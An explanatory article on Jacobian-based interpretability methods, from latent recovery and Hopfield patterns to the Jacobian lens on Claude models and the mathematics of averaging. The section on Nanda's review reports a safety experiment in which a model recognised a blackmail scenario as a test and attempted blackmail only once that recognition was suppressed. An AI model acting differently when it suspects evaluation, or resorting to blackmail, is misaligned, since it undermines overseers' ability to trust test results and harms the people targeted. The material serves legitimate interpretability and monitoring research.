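Inverting the Jacobian isn't enough on its own. A simpler encoder also recovers both latents by outputting x₁ and x₃, but the pseudoinverse of its Jacobian has rows (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), so neuron two appears to carry neither latent. Both encoders recover the latents perfectly on the data because x₁ − x₂ + x₃ is zero in every recording, and an encoder can respond to this combination in any way without changing its outputs there. The bank in the previous section used the same freedom when it added taxes to its classifier.

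Regularisation can remove this freedom. If training also penalises the sum of the squared derivatives, it favours the first encoder, whose sum is 1.33, over the second, whose sum is 2.

The argument extends to any number of latents and neurons (own derivation). Suppose contrastive training recovers the latents up to an invertible linear map L. At any point, the encoder's Jacobian J_g then satisfies J_g J_f = L, which means

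J_g = L J_f⁺ + V, with V J_f = 0

where J_f⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the mixing function's Jacobian. V describes how the encoder responds to changes that never occur in the data. Its rows are perpendicular to those of L J_f⁺, so for a given L the sum of squares is smallest when V is zero. The pseudoinverse of J_g is then J_f L⁻¹, the map we wanted apart from the leftover L.

As in the previous section, the zeros are reliable only if L leaves the latents unmixed, or mixes them only within groups that we treat as single units. In the example, an encoder with outputs s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ gives the rows (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0.5, −0.5). Only the second row contains a zero, so neuron two appears to be the only selective neuron, even though it is the only one that responds to both latents.

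Noise can also cause errors, because real neurons don't satisfy an exact equation such as x₁ − x₂ + x₃ = 0. If neuron two is very noisy, the most accurate encoder gives it little weight and mostly uses the other two. Inverting that encoder's Jacobian gives neuron two a row close to zero, even though it responds to both latents (own inference). A small value can therefore reflect noise in a neuron rather than a weak response to the latents.

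Schneider and colleagues show theoretically that xCEBRA has favourable properties for identifying the Jacobian of the process that generated the data. They report that, on synthetic data with a known map, it reliably distinguished the Jacobian's zero entries from its nonzero ones. It outperformed other gradient methods, feature ablation (which removes inputs and measures the effect) and Shapley values (which average an input's contribution over many combinations of inputs). The true map is unknown for real neural recordings, so a similar result there could only be checked indirectly, for example against what experiments have established about particular cells.

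### Recovering stored patterns from a decoder

A decoder maps latents to observations, so its Jacobian needs no inversion. In *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders*, Biroli, Welling and Vitelli (2026) used a decoder's Jacobian to recover the patterns stored in a Hopfield model, a simple model of memory from physics. The model has N units called spins, each +1 or −1, whose interactions favour P stored patterns. Each pattern is a list of N values of +1 or −1.

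Although the spins are correlated, they become independent once we know a vector z of P collective variables. The log-odds that spin n is +1 rather than −1 are then

ℓₙ(z) = c(ξz)ₙ

where the columns of the matrix ξ are the patterns and c depends on the temperature and the strength of the interactions. A VAE whose decoder gives each spin a separate probability can learn this structure from samples. But it may learn the latents Rz instead of z, for some invertible matrix R. The Jacobian of its log-odds is then cξR⁻¹, and each column is a mixture of the patterns.

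Linear ICA can undo the mixture by treating each spin as one sample, so the patterns correspond to the voices and the spins to moments in time. With two patterns, the rows of ξ are corners of a square, and R⁻¹ turns the square into a parallelogram, as in the example with two microphones. ICA can recover the square because random patterns of +1 and −1 are independent and far from Gaussian.

Biroli and colleagues draw 512 latent points from the trained model's prior, compute the decoder's Jacobian at each and average the results. They then apply FastICA, a standard algorithm for linear ICA, and keep only the sign of each entry. This procedure doesn't determine the order of the patterns or the overall sign of each one, but neither affects the energy of the Hopfield model.

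They assume that the remaining freedom is linear, but averaging the Jacobian over points lets the method work more generally (own derivation). Suppose the model learns the latents h(z) for some smooth invertible h. The model's Jacobian is then cξJ_h⁻¹, which varies from point to point. Because ξ is the same everywhere, the average is cξM, where M is the average of J_h⁻¹, and ICA can remove M as long as it is invertible. If h transforms each latent separately, M is diagonal with no zeros on the diagonal. If h mixes the latents, however, derivatives with opposite signs can cancel and make M singular. The argument also requires the true log-odds to be linear in z, since otherwise there would be no single ξ to factor out.

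With 64 spins and four patterns, Biroli and colleagues recovered every pattern perfectly at every temperature. They also report accuracy above 95% well beyond the classical storage limit of about 0.138 patterns per spin, with some degradation at 16 patterns. That limit is about nine patterns for 64 spins (own calculation). They trained models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 patterns, so the claim about exceeding the limit seems to rest only on the 16-pattern models.

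The test was easier than a real application because Biroli and colleagues ran FastICA five times and kept the result closest to the true patterns, which a user wouldn't know. A user could instead judge each run by how close its outputs are to two opposite values before taking their signs (own suggestion). Correlated patterns would be harder to recover because FastICA forces its outputs to be uncorrelated. Two patterns that agree at three-quarters of the spins have a correlation of 0.5, so FastICA can't return both exactly (own calculation).

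The method also fails when a few collective variables can't explain the correlations. In the two-dimensional Ising model of magnetism, each spin interacts only with its neighbours on a grid. A VAE with one latent reproduced the averages of individual spins but not the correlations between pairs. Its decoder still has a Jacobian, so the derivatives alone would not reveal the failure. Biroli and colleagues therefore estimate how much dependence remains between the spins once the latents are known. The estimate was indistinguishable from zero for the Hopfield model but not for the Ising model.

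They also applied a VAE with two latents to recordings of 40 cells in a salamander's retina during repeated showings of a film clip. The model reproduced how often activity patterns occurred in groups of ten cells and how similar the whole population's activity was at different moments. They read two "stored patterns" directly from the weights of a linear decoder, without the ICA step. Mixing the latents, and adjusting the prior and decoder to match, would give the same predictions but different patterns. The model's prior requires independent latents, which would rule out such mixtures if the true collective variables were independent and non-Gaussian, but the good fit doesn't show that they are (own inference). The recordings therefore support the claim that two collective variables are enough more strongly than they support these two particular patterns.

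### A graph, a support pattern or a set of directions

| | Causal discovery | xCEBRA | Hopfield patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | Encoder's Jacobian | Pseudoinverse of the encoder's Jacobian | Averaged Jacobian of the decoder, after linear ICA |
| Main requirement | Componentwise recovery of the noise terms | Recovery of each latent or group, and an encoder that ignores changes absent from the data | Log-odds linear in the latents, and independent non-Gaussian patterns |
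| What the readout then guarantees | The graph of direct causes | The support pattern: which inputs respond to which latent or group | The direction of each pattern, up to order and sign |
| What can still mislead | Weak effects and hidden common causes | Noisy inputs and leftover mixing between groups | Correlated patterns and too few spins |

The first two guarantees concern zeros, but a Hopfield pattern has none, since every spin takes part in every pattern. Only the signs carry information, so the method has to recover whole columns of the Jacobian.

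Causal discovery and xCEBRA both start from an encoder's Jacobian, but only xCEBRA inverts it. In the three-variable chain, inverting the Jacobian would bring back the entry ab and suggest an arrow from x₁ to x₃, although x₁ affects x₃ only through x₂. In the three-neuron example, skipping the inversion would wrongly suggest that neuron three responds to s₁.

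## How the Jacobian lens reads a language model

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes a middle-layer activation from a language model trained in the ordinary way and translates it into words from the model's vocabulary. No recovery theorem covers this method. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to identify the concepts that an activation makes a model likely to mention, now or later, even if the words never appear in its output.

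### From an activation to a list of words

The unembedding matrix W_U is made to read the final residual-stream vector at each token position. The vector in a middle layer may use different coordinates, so we can't rely on W_U to read it directly. The J-lens first converts it:

1. Run the model on a prompt and differentiate the final residual stream with respect to the activation h_ℓ,t at layer ℓ and position t. Include the effects on position t itself and on every later position t′, because attention carries information forward.
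2. Average these Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 prompts, each 128 tokens long, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. This gives one square matrix per layer:

   J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

3. Multiply the activation of interest by J_ℓ.
4. Apply the model's usual last steps, which are a normalisation, the unembedding matrix and a softmax:

   lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

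The readout is the list of tokens with the highest scores. The first two steps happen once per model, so reading a new activation takes little compute.

The published code sums the final vectors over all positions and differentiates the sum, rather than computing a separate Jacobian for each pair of positions. This takes one backward pass per entry of the residual stream. If all prompts have the same length and every pair of positions has equal weight, using the sum instead of the average only multiplies J_ℓ by a constant, which the normalisation removes (own calculation). The default version for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, leaves out the last layer because including it sometimes made the readouts noisier.

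Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians across prompts because the Jacobian from a single prompt combines a general tendency to mention a concept with the concept's particular use in that prompt. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies what averaging actually selects.

A model with two residual-stream entries and three tokens can illustrate the method (own calculation). Suppose the Jacobian has rows (1, 2) and (1, 0) on prompt A, and rows (−1, 2) and (1, 2) on prompt B. The average Jacobian has rows (0, 2) and (1, 1). The table shows the readout of the activation h = (1, 3) without normalisation, which doesn't affect the ranking here.

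| Token | Row of W_U | Row of W_U J | Score with A's Jacobian | Score with B's Jacobian | J-lens score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| dog | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| fish | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 6 | −2 | 2 |

The J-lens ranks "cat" first, although "dog" scores highest with prompt B's Jacobian. After normalisation and softmax, the three tokens get probabilities of about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21.

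Each row of W_U J is the J-lens vector for one token, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the activation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) makes this exact by folding the linear parts of the final normalisation into the unembedding matrix. Because averaging is linear, a small step of fixed length along a J-lens vector then raises the token's score more than the same step in any other direction, to first order and on average across contexts.

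A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but step 3 of the readout multiplies it by the whole activation, as if the later layers were linear and had no constant term (own inference). The readout should therefore not be taken as a forecast of what the model will write next.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, an older method, applies the unembedding matrix directly to a middle-layer activation, which is equivalent to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix. In the example, it would give "cat" a score of 1, "dog" 3 and "fish" −2, ranking "dog" first. An independent reimplementation in *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* confirmed that the two lenses give identical outputs when J_ℓ is the identity. The logit lens works well in late layers, where the residual stream is already close to its final form.

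The tuned lens also uses a matrix for each layer, plus a constant vector, but it learns them by training the readout to match the model's final predictions. This fitted map can use anything correlated with the activation, while a derivative holds everything else fixed. Suppose a token's score is 2h + 3c, where h is the activation being read and c is an activation at another position that equals h on average. Regressing the score on h alone gives a slope of 5, while the derivative with respect to h is 2 (own calculation).

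Stein's lemma implies that least-squares regression would give exactly the averaged Jacobian if the activations were Gaussian and the output depended on nothing else (own inference). Real activations aren't Gaussian, and a language model's output also depends on the rest of the text, so the two approaches can differ.

Gurnee and colleagues use one prompt whose answer is "red" and which requires the model to work out an unstated intermediate, Mars. With the layers numbered from 0 to 100, the tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onwards. The J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red" in later layers, but before layer 58 it gives fragments such as "vah".

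They then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediates, counting how often the right word appeared among the top tokens at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. With the tuned lens, the right word almost never appeared on two sets where the readout position came just before a full stop or a line break, so the next token had little to do with the intermediate. On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

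The tuned lens, however, was best at predicting the model's next token at every layer, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-lens's weaker prediction as an advantage, since they want to see intermediate steps and not the answer. We therefore can't judge a J-lens by how well it predicts the output.

Gurnee and colleagues got fairly consistent results when they took the median of the Jacobians instead of the mean, held attention patterns fixed during differentiation, or counted only present or only future positions. Fixing the attention patterns did sometimes increase the causal effect of the directions. The Jacobian lens beat both older lenses with only ten prompts, and increasing the number to 1,000 improved it modestly.

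### More tokens than dimensions

A ranked list doesn't settle which concepts make up an activation, because J-lens vectors overlap. A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has entries, so some vectors must be combinations of others. In the example, the vector for "cat" is the sum of the vectors for "dog" and "fish":

(0, 2) = (1, 1) + (−1, 1)

The activation (1, 3) is therefore one "cat" plus one "dog", but it is also two "dogs" plus one "fish". Infinitely many mixtures in between also fit exactly, so we can't tell from the activation alone whether "fish" is part of it.

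Gurnee and colleagues narrow the choice by allowing only a small number k of vectors, with no negative coefficients. If k = 1 in the example, the best approximation is 1.5 times "cat", which is a distance of 1 from the activation, while the best multiple of "dog" is 1.41 away. If k = 2, the choice is still ambiguous, because "cat" plus "dog" and "fish" plus twice "dog" both match the activation exactly (own calculation). Exact ties should be rare in a residual stream with thousands of entries and k at most 25, but near ties between related words are likely (own inference).

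The J-space is the set of all points that such sparse, non-negative combinations can reach. Despite its name, it isn't a linear subspace. The J-lens vectors typically span the whole residual stream, so any subspace containing them all would include every possible activation. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and the rest is the remainder. Gurnee and colleagues usually keep k at or below 25, their estimate of how many vectors are meaningfully active at once, and they acknowledge that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. With k set to the typical number of active vectors for each layer, the J-space part never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random vectors would explain.

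Gradient pursuit finds the J-space part by building up the combination one vector at a time. It resolves ambiguities greedily, so it can pick a near-synonym when the concept itself is only starting to form. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses this method alongside a ranking by dot product. The two can give different impressions. In the example, all three tokens have positive dot products, although "cat" and "dog" are enough to account for the activation.

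### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether J-lens vectors affect what a model does, Gurnee and colleagues exchange one for another. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the J-lens vectors for a source token and a target token, and V† its pseudoinverse. The swap is

c = V†h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where c holds the activation's two coordinates along these vectors and σ exchanges them. If the coordinates are 5 for "Soccer" and 1 for "Rugby", they become 1 and 5. The part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors stays as it was.

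In the first experiment, the prompt told the model to think of an item in one of 14 categories and then name it in one word. When the category was sport, "Soccer" appeared strongly in the readout just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". After a swap at every token position, it answered "Rugby". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that this result rules out the J-space being a passive record of a decision made elsewhere.

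The swap is weaker evidence than it seems. A J-lens vector is defined as the direction that raises a particular token's score, so adding the "Rugby" vector should make the model more likely to say "Rugby" even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to choose its answer (own inference).

A second version of the experiment partly addresses this objection by starting from a representation of each concept that doesn't depend on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, using k = 16, and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance. Even so, swapping along the J-space parts put the target among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 88% for pure J-lens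 vectors and 5% for the remainders.

These percentages compare changes that Gurnee and colleagues rescaled to the same length. A J-space part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the concept vector's length, while the remainder has about 97%. Equalising them therefore enlarges the J-space part almost four times as much as the remainder (own calculation). The result shows that the J-space part has a much greater effect for its size, but not how much of the concept's effect comes from that part when both have their natural lengths.

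Another experiment distinguished holding a concept from saying it immediately. Gurnee and colleagues warned the model in the prompt that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report any it detected. They added a single J-lens vector to the activations on the user's message, then checked which word the model produced at the point in its reply where it named the thought. Across 100 concepts, the model named the right one in most trials. After they injected "lightning", for example, the model produced the word at that point but not earlier in its reply. The J-space part of a concept vector worked nearly as well as a pure J-lens vector, while the remainder rarely worked even at several times the strength.

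### Changing a step in the model's reasoning

Swaps that change an intermediate step are better evidence, because the output should then be a different word from the one swapped in. One prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and the model answers 8. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to 6.

Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate in this way led the model to rank the answer implied by the new intermediate first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap could bypass the reasoning if, for example, the vector for "ant" contained some of the vector for "6". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier, at the median, than swaps of the answer, which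 suggests that later layers compute the answer from the intermediate.

They then repeated the split on 90 two-step questions. This time, they represented each intermediate by its average activation over prompts that implied it in different ways, minus the average over all intermediates. The J-space part, with k = 25, accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the variance. The table shows the results of both experiments.

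| What the swap exchanged | Naming an item: target in the top five | Two-step question: implied answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part only | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder only | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder only, with the relevant J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder had a larger effect on reasoning than on naming. Later layers might have used it to rebuild the concept in the J-space, so the last row shows what happens when they can't. Gurnee and colleagues ran the model once without a swap, recorded the J-lens coordinates for the original concept, and kept them at those values during the swap. Most of the remaining effect disappeared, and they conclude that the remainder works through the J-space.

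However, holding the coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept in place. The "spider" coordinates would continue to favour the answer 8, so the remainder could affect the answer independently but too weakly to overcome them (own inference). Either way, the coordinates strongly influence the result.

Swaps were less reliable across a wider range of facts. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in prompts that asked for different facts about each, such as a country's capital or language. The implied answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, while no number swaps succeeded. Swaps failed more often when the original activation had little similarity to the source concept's J-lens vector. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or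 represent them in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words.

### A word can appear without being used

The experiments also limit what we can conclude from seeing a word in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages, each in a language that the text never named. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in all the tasks, although the swap changed the results of only some.

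A model can also use information that the readout doesn't show, so a word's absence from the readout isn't evidence that the model lacks the information. In another test, the model continued passages with line breaks at a regular width, and it broke its own lines at about the right place. This requires tracking the number of characters in a line, yet number words were almost entirely absent from the readout. When the model was asked directly for the line's length, number words appeared in the readout, and swapping them changed the answer.

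### Limitations and Nanda's review

The lens has only one vector per token, so it can show "blackmail" only as the fragment "black", and it may not show an abstract concept with no short name at all. Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this limit with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the activations at the end of passages that led up to it, subtracted the average for the other words, and multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix of the activations. Stein's lemma suggests that this should approximate the J-lens. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped the intermediate steps and showed the answer.

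A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" can appear together without showing which belongs to which. At some positions, the top tokens make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether they are noise, a concept without a name or something meaningful they failed to recognise. Readouts are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. These layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or an average over all the layers in between may be too crude to find what they do contain. For such reasons, Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to detect a model's harmful plans.

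Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment, including Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. His group reproduced some of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, averaging over only 25 prompts. Nanda finds the evidence for shared intermediate variables convincing, especially the reasoning swaps. He expects such variables because a model that works in several steps has to store its intermediate results somewhere, and a consistent direction for each concept lets many parts of the network use that concept.

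He thinks the J-lens is a useful approximation to these variables, but not necessarily the right one. It will miss concepts that don't correspond to tokens, and it will produce false positives because an averaged Jacobian is a crude estimate. He expects these errors to matter more for interventions than for reading, because removing an inaccurate direction removes only part of the concept, and pushing harder to compensate also amplifies the error.

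He also suggests why the lens outperforms the logit lens. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" immediately, although the word is unlikely to come next and may be useful only several tokens later. A lens that includes later positions can detect this early retrieval. Nanda notes that in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to the present position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

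His main disagreement concerns an experiment on safety testing. In an artificial scenario in which the model could resort to blackmail, the readout contained words such as "fake" and "fictional". Without intervention, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs and attempted blackmail in none of 180. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions for words of this kind, the model wrote that it was a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They conclude that recognising the test had helped prevent blackmail.

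Nanda suggests that removing the directions may simply stop the model from writing words like "test", which then changes how its reasoning continues. He still thinks there is probably some real effect, because the model never attempted blackmail in the original runs where it didn't mention a test. There were about 52 of these runs, and if the true rate had been 13 in 180, the chance of seeing no attempts would have been about 2% (own calculation, treating the runs as independent). However, these runs may differ from the others in more than whether the model mentioned a test, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

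Nanda therefore recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses about a model's behaviour and other methods to test them. For example, he was impressed that the lens showed "injection" and "fake" while a model read fabricated search results. The model's reply was odd, and these words suggested an explanation that he wouldn't have thought of himself. He is less willing to use the lens to confirm an explanation until there is more data on how often it produces false positives.

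## What averaging and coordinates do to the Jacobian lens

The average of many Jacobians can look unlike any of them. Mitchell Ostrow and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (October 2026), computed 768 Jacobians for each of four open language models. The singular values of each model's average Jacobian followed a clearly different pattern from those of the individual matrices. Each Jacobian correctly describes a small change on one prompt, but the J-lens output depends on which effects remain after averaging.

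### Which effects survive

Let v be a direction of length 1 in a middle layer, and let K be the Jacobian from the activation there to the final residual-stream vector some number of tokens later. A small push along v then changes that final vector in proportion to Kv. Ostrow and colleagues describe the effect with three quantities:

- The magnitude a(v) is the average length of Kv over all contexts and all later tokens.
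- The lag coherence ρ_τ(v) is the share of that length that remains after we average Kv over later tokens within each context.
- The context coherence ρ_c(v) is the share of the remaining length that is left after we also average over contexts.

Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. If J is the averaged Jacobian, multiplying the three quantities gives the length of its response:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

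For example (own calculation), suppose a push along v changes one entry of the final vector by 6 at the next token and by 2 at the token after that in context A. In context B, the changes are 2 and −6. The average size of these four effects is 4. Averaging within each context leaves 4 and −2, whose average size is 3, so the lag coherence is 3/4. Averaging those two values over the contexts leaves 1, so the context coherence is 1/3. The product of the average size and the two coherences is 1. For a push along another direction that always changes the entry by 2, the product is 2. The second direction therefore has twice the weight in the lens, although its effects are half as large on average.

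The formula holds for any collection of matrices, so experiments can't confirm or refute it, but they can show whether the features we care about have steady effects. Ostrow and colleagues use the formula to explain two of Gurnee and colleagues' findings. The first is that when the model was told to concentrate on one topic while working on another, the lens showed the topic it was told to concentrate on, presumably because that topic had a similar effect at every token. The second is that the J-space explained little of the variance in activations. That variance doesn't appear in the formula, so a direction can be prominent in the lens even if activations hardly vary along it.

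The directions that J stretches most are not themselves J-lens vectors. If J has singular values σᵢ, input directions vᵢ and output directions uᵢ, the J-lens vector for a token with unembedding vector w is

Jᵀw = Σᵢ σᵢ (uᵢ · w) vᵢ

Each token's vector is therefore a mixture of the input directions. A direction has a large weight if J stretches it strongly and the result points towards the token's unembedding vector.

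### Tests on hidden Markov models

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on data with known latents. They generated the data with hidden Markov models, in which unobserved states change at random and produce the visible tokens. Each model had three independent latents, and in most experiments each latent moved around a ring of eight positions. At every step, a latent either advanced by a fixed number of places, plus or minus one, or jumped to a random position. Only about a fifth of the tokens showed the positions, so a good predictor had to remember them.

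They first derived the three quantities for the optimal predictor, a Bayes filter. They then trained two-layer transformers on the same data, with eight random seeds per experiment, until they predicted about as well as the filter. Finally, they ranked the lens's directions by singular value and checked which latent each one matched, both before the first layer and between the two layers.

| Quantity varied | Setting for each latent | Predicted value | Order found in the transformers |
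|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Chance of not jumping: 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.50, 1.23, 0.82 | As predicted in every seed |
| Lag coherence | Turn per token: 0°, 90°, 180° | 1, 0.35, 0.24 | As predicted, except in one seed at the second depth |
| Context coherence | Consistency of the displayed position: 1, 0.75, 0 | 1, 0.75, 0 | As predicted, but with more noise |

In the third experiment, each ring had two positions, and a key in the previous token determined whether a token showed the true position or the opposite one. With a consistency of 0, the key reversed the position half the time, so the same token meant opposite positions in different contexts. The transformers' context coherence varied less across the latents than the filter's. It was well above 0 for the least consistent latent and below the filter's values for the other two. Several of the lens's directions also matched something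 other than the three latents, such as the key or whether the current token showed the positions.

The theory also predicts when one latent should overtake another. Suppose one latent turns by 90° per token and has a 0.95 chance of not jumping. A latent that doesn't turn should overtake it once its own chance of not jumping exceeds about 0.65 (own calculation from the published formula). The Bayes filter matched such predictions almost exactly. In 220 transformers trained around the predicted crossing points, the actual crossings differed from the predictions by up to about 0.07, in opposite directions at the two depths.

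These results support the theory for small models in which independent latents appear directly in the tokens. Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only toy models, and for the transformers they used the theory to predict only the order of the latents. They also propose a variant of the lens that gives later tokens alternating weights to find fast-changing features. It worked as intended in the toy task, though the published comparison comes from one seed.

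### The average as a regression slope

An earlier account describes the J-lens as an approximate prediction of the model's present and future final vectors. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, base this on Stein's lemma. Write f(h) for the average final vector that follows an activation h, with p the probability density of h, μ its mean and Σ its covariance matrix. The argument has three steps:

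1. Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to the density, which gives E[J_f(h)] = −E[f(h) s(h)ᵀ]. Here s(h) is the gradient of log p(h). The density must fall off fast enough for the boundary terms to vanish.
2. If h is Gaussian, s(h) = −Σ⁻¹(h − μ).
3. Substituting this gives E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹, which is the slope of the best linear prediction of f(h) from h.

Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, since a few entries can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If f is linear, the average derivative and the regression slope are equal for every distribution. Otherwise, the gap between them depends on both the distribution of the activations and the curvature of f. Take f(h) = h³, where h has mean 0 and variance 1 (own calculation). The average derivative is 3 for any such distribution. The regression slope is also 3 if h is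 Gaussian, but it is 6 for a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, and 1.8 for a uniform one.

Yan and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They show that the gap equals the covariance between f(h) and the part of s(h) that differs from the Gaussian formula. In Qwen3-8B, they found that this error and the error from curvature both shrink towards the output, which could explain why early-layer readouts make little sense. However, their formula for the total error adds a squared error in the final vector to a squared difference between two matrices, which have different units. The matrix difference should first be weighted by the covariance of the activations (own calculation).

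The account also treats the final vector as a function of a single activation, although the vector depends on the rest of the text too. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows how much this kind of gap can matter by splitting the difference between a regression's prediction and the average first-order effect of an intervention into three exact terms. The first is the non-Gaussian error described above. The second comes from other activations that vary along with the one in the regression. The third arises when the size of the intervention varies with the model's sensitivity, so it is zero when the intervention has a fixed size.

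They compared the two kinds of prediction for features found by sparse autoencoders in four combinations of model and autoencoder. In the median case, the regression's prediction was tens to hundreds of times larger than the gradient's. When they switched off a single feature and this caused a change, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly 91% to 97% of the time, and the regression only 17% to 35%. Their regressions used one feature at a time, so these figures don't measure the error in Yan and colleagues' account of the J-lens. But the figures do suggest that we should read the J-lens as an average of derivatives rather than a fitted prediction.

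Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. They rebuilt the lens from the 20% of pairs with the largest Jacobians and counted how many combinations of layer and position had a known intermediate concept among the lens's top ten tokens. The average count over six tasks rose from 18.7 to 22.1, although the count for multi-step questions fell slightly. Using only the top 1% of pairs lowered the average to 16.5. Pairs with small effects therefore seem to add noise, but a lens built from very few pairs loses useful information.

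### Averaging a spurious solution

Averaging doesn't solve the identifiability problem. Take the earlier twisted-Gaussian encoder, which rotates each point by (π/4)r² and whose Jacobian has a determinant of 1 everywhere. We can calculate its average Jacobian exactly with Stein's lemma, because the inputs really are Gaussian (own calculation):

| Encoder | Rows of the average Jacobian | Determinant of the average |
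|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 |
| Spurious | (−0.12, −0.26) and (0.26, −0.12) | 0.08 |

The spurious average is a rotation by 115° that also shrinks lengths to 29% of the original. Every individual Jacobian preserves area, but the average is small because the rotations point in different directions and mostly cancel. In the terms of the coherence theory, the effects are large but inconsistent across inputs. Someone who read only the average would wrongly conclude that both outputs respond weakly to both inputs.

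If the twist angle is cr², the average Jacobian shrinks lengths by a factor of 1 + 4c², so it is close to zero when c = 5. Encoders with different values of c fit the recordings equally well. Averaging turns each encoder's varying Jacobian into a single matrix, but that matrix still depends on which encoder training produced.

A separate problem is that the Jacobian depends on how the model behaves away from the data. Guo and colleagues extend the argument of Anders and colleagues from a classifier's inputs to hidden activations. If some combination of activations is zero on every natural prompt, adding a multiple of it to the output leaves the output unchanged on those prompts but changes the derivative by the same amount on each. The average derivative therefore changes by that amount too, however many prompts we use.

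Averaging can also erase information that the individual Jacobians contain. Suppose the Jacobian has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) in one context and (1, 0) and (0, 3) in another (own calculation). Each matrix stretches the two axes by different amounts, so its singular directions are the axes. The average has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) and stretches every direction equally, so any pair of perpendicular directions can serve as its singular directions. Ostrow and colleagues prove that this can happen in any number of dimensions. The average Jacobian for the twisted Gaussian also has two equal singular values.

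### What a change of coordinates preserves

We can rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates, h′ = Ah, for any invertible matrix A, and have the later layers undo the change. The final layer stays the same, so the averaged Jacobian becomes J′ = JA⁻¹, and

J′h′ = JA⁻¹Ah = Jh

The token scores are therefore unchanged. But each J-lens vector v becomes A⁻ᵀv, while an activation or steering vector is multiplied by A. A J-lens vector is a gradient, and steering uses it as a displacement. This gives consistent results only if gradients and displacements transform in the same way, which happens when A is a rotation or reflection. Scaling the whole layer by a single factor is also harmless if we adjust the size of the displacement to match.

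The three-token example from the previous section shows what else can change. Suppose we double the first entry of the activation and leave the second alone (own calculation):

| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (1, 3) | (2, 3) |
| J-lens vectors for "cat", "dog" and "fish" | (0, 2), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | (0, 2), (0.5, 1), (−0.5, 1) |
| Token scores | 6, 4, 2 | 6, 4, 2 |
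| Cosine similarity of "dog" and "fish" | 0 | 0.60 |
| Best approximation by one token's vector | "cat" | "dog" |
| Rise in "cat" when steering raises "dog" by 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Token scores after swapping "cat" and "dog" | 6, 4, 2 | 15, 7.4, 7.6 |

In the original coordinates, the activation is one "cat" plus one "dog", so swapping the two coefficients does nothing. In the new coordinates, the activation is −0.5 times "cat" plus 4 times "dog", so the same swap changes it greatly. The two networks compute the same function, so a failed swap might reflect the choice of coordinates rather than the absence of the concept.

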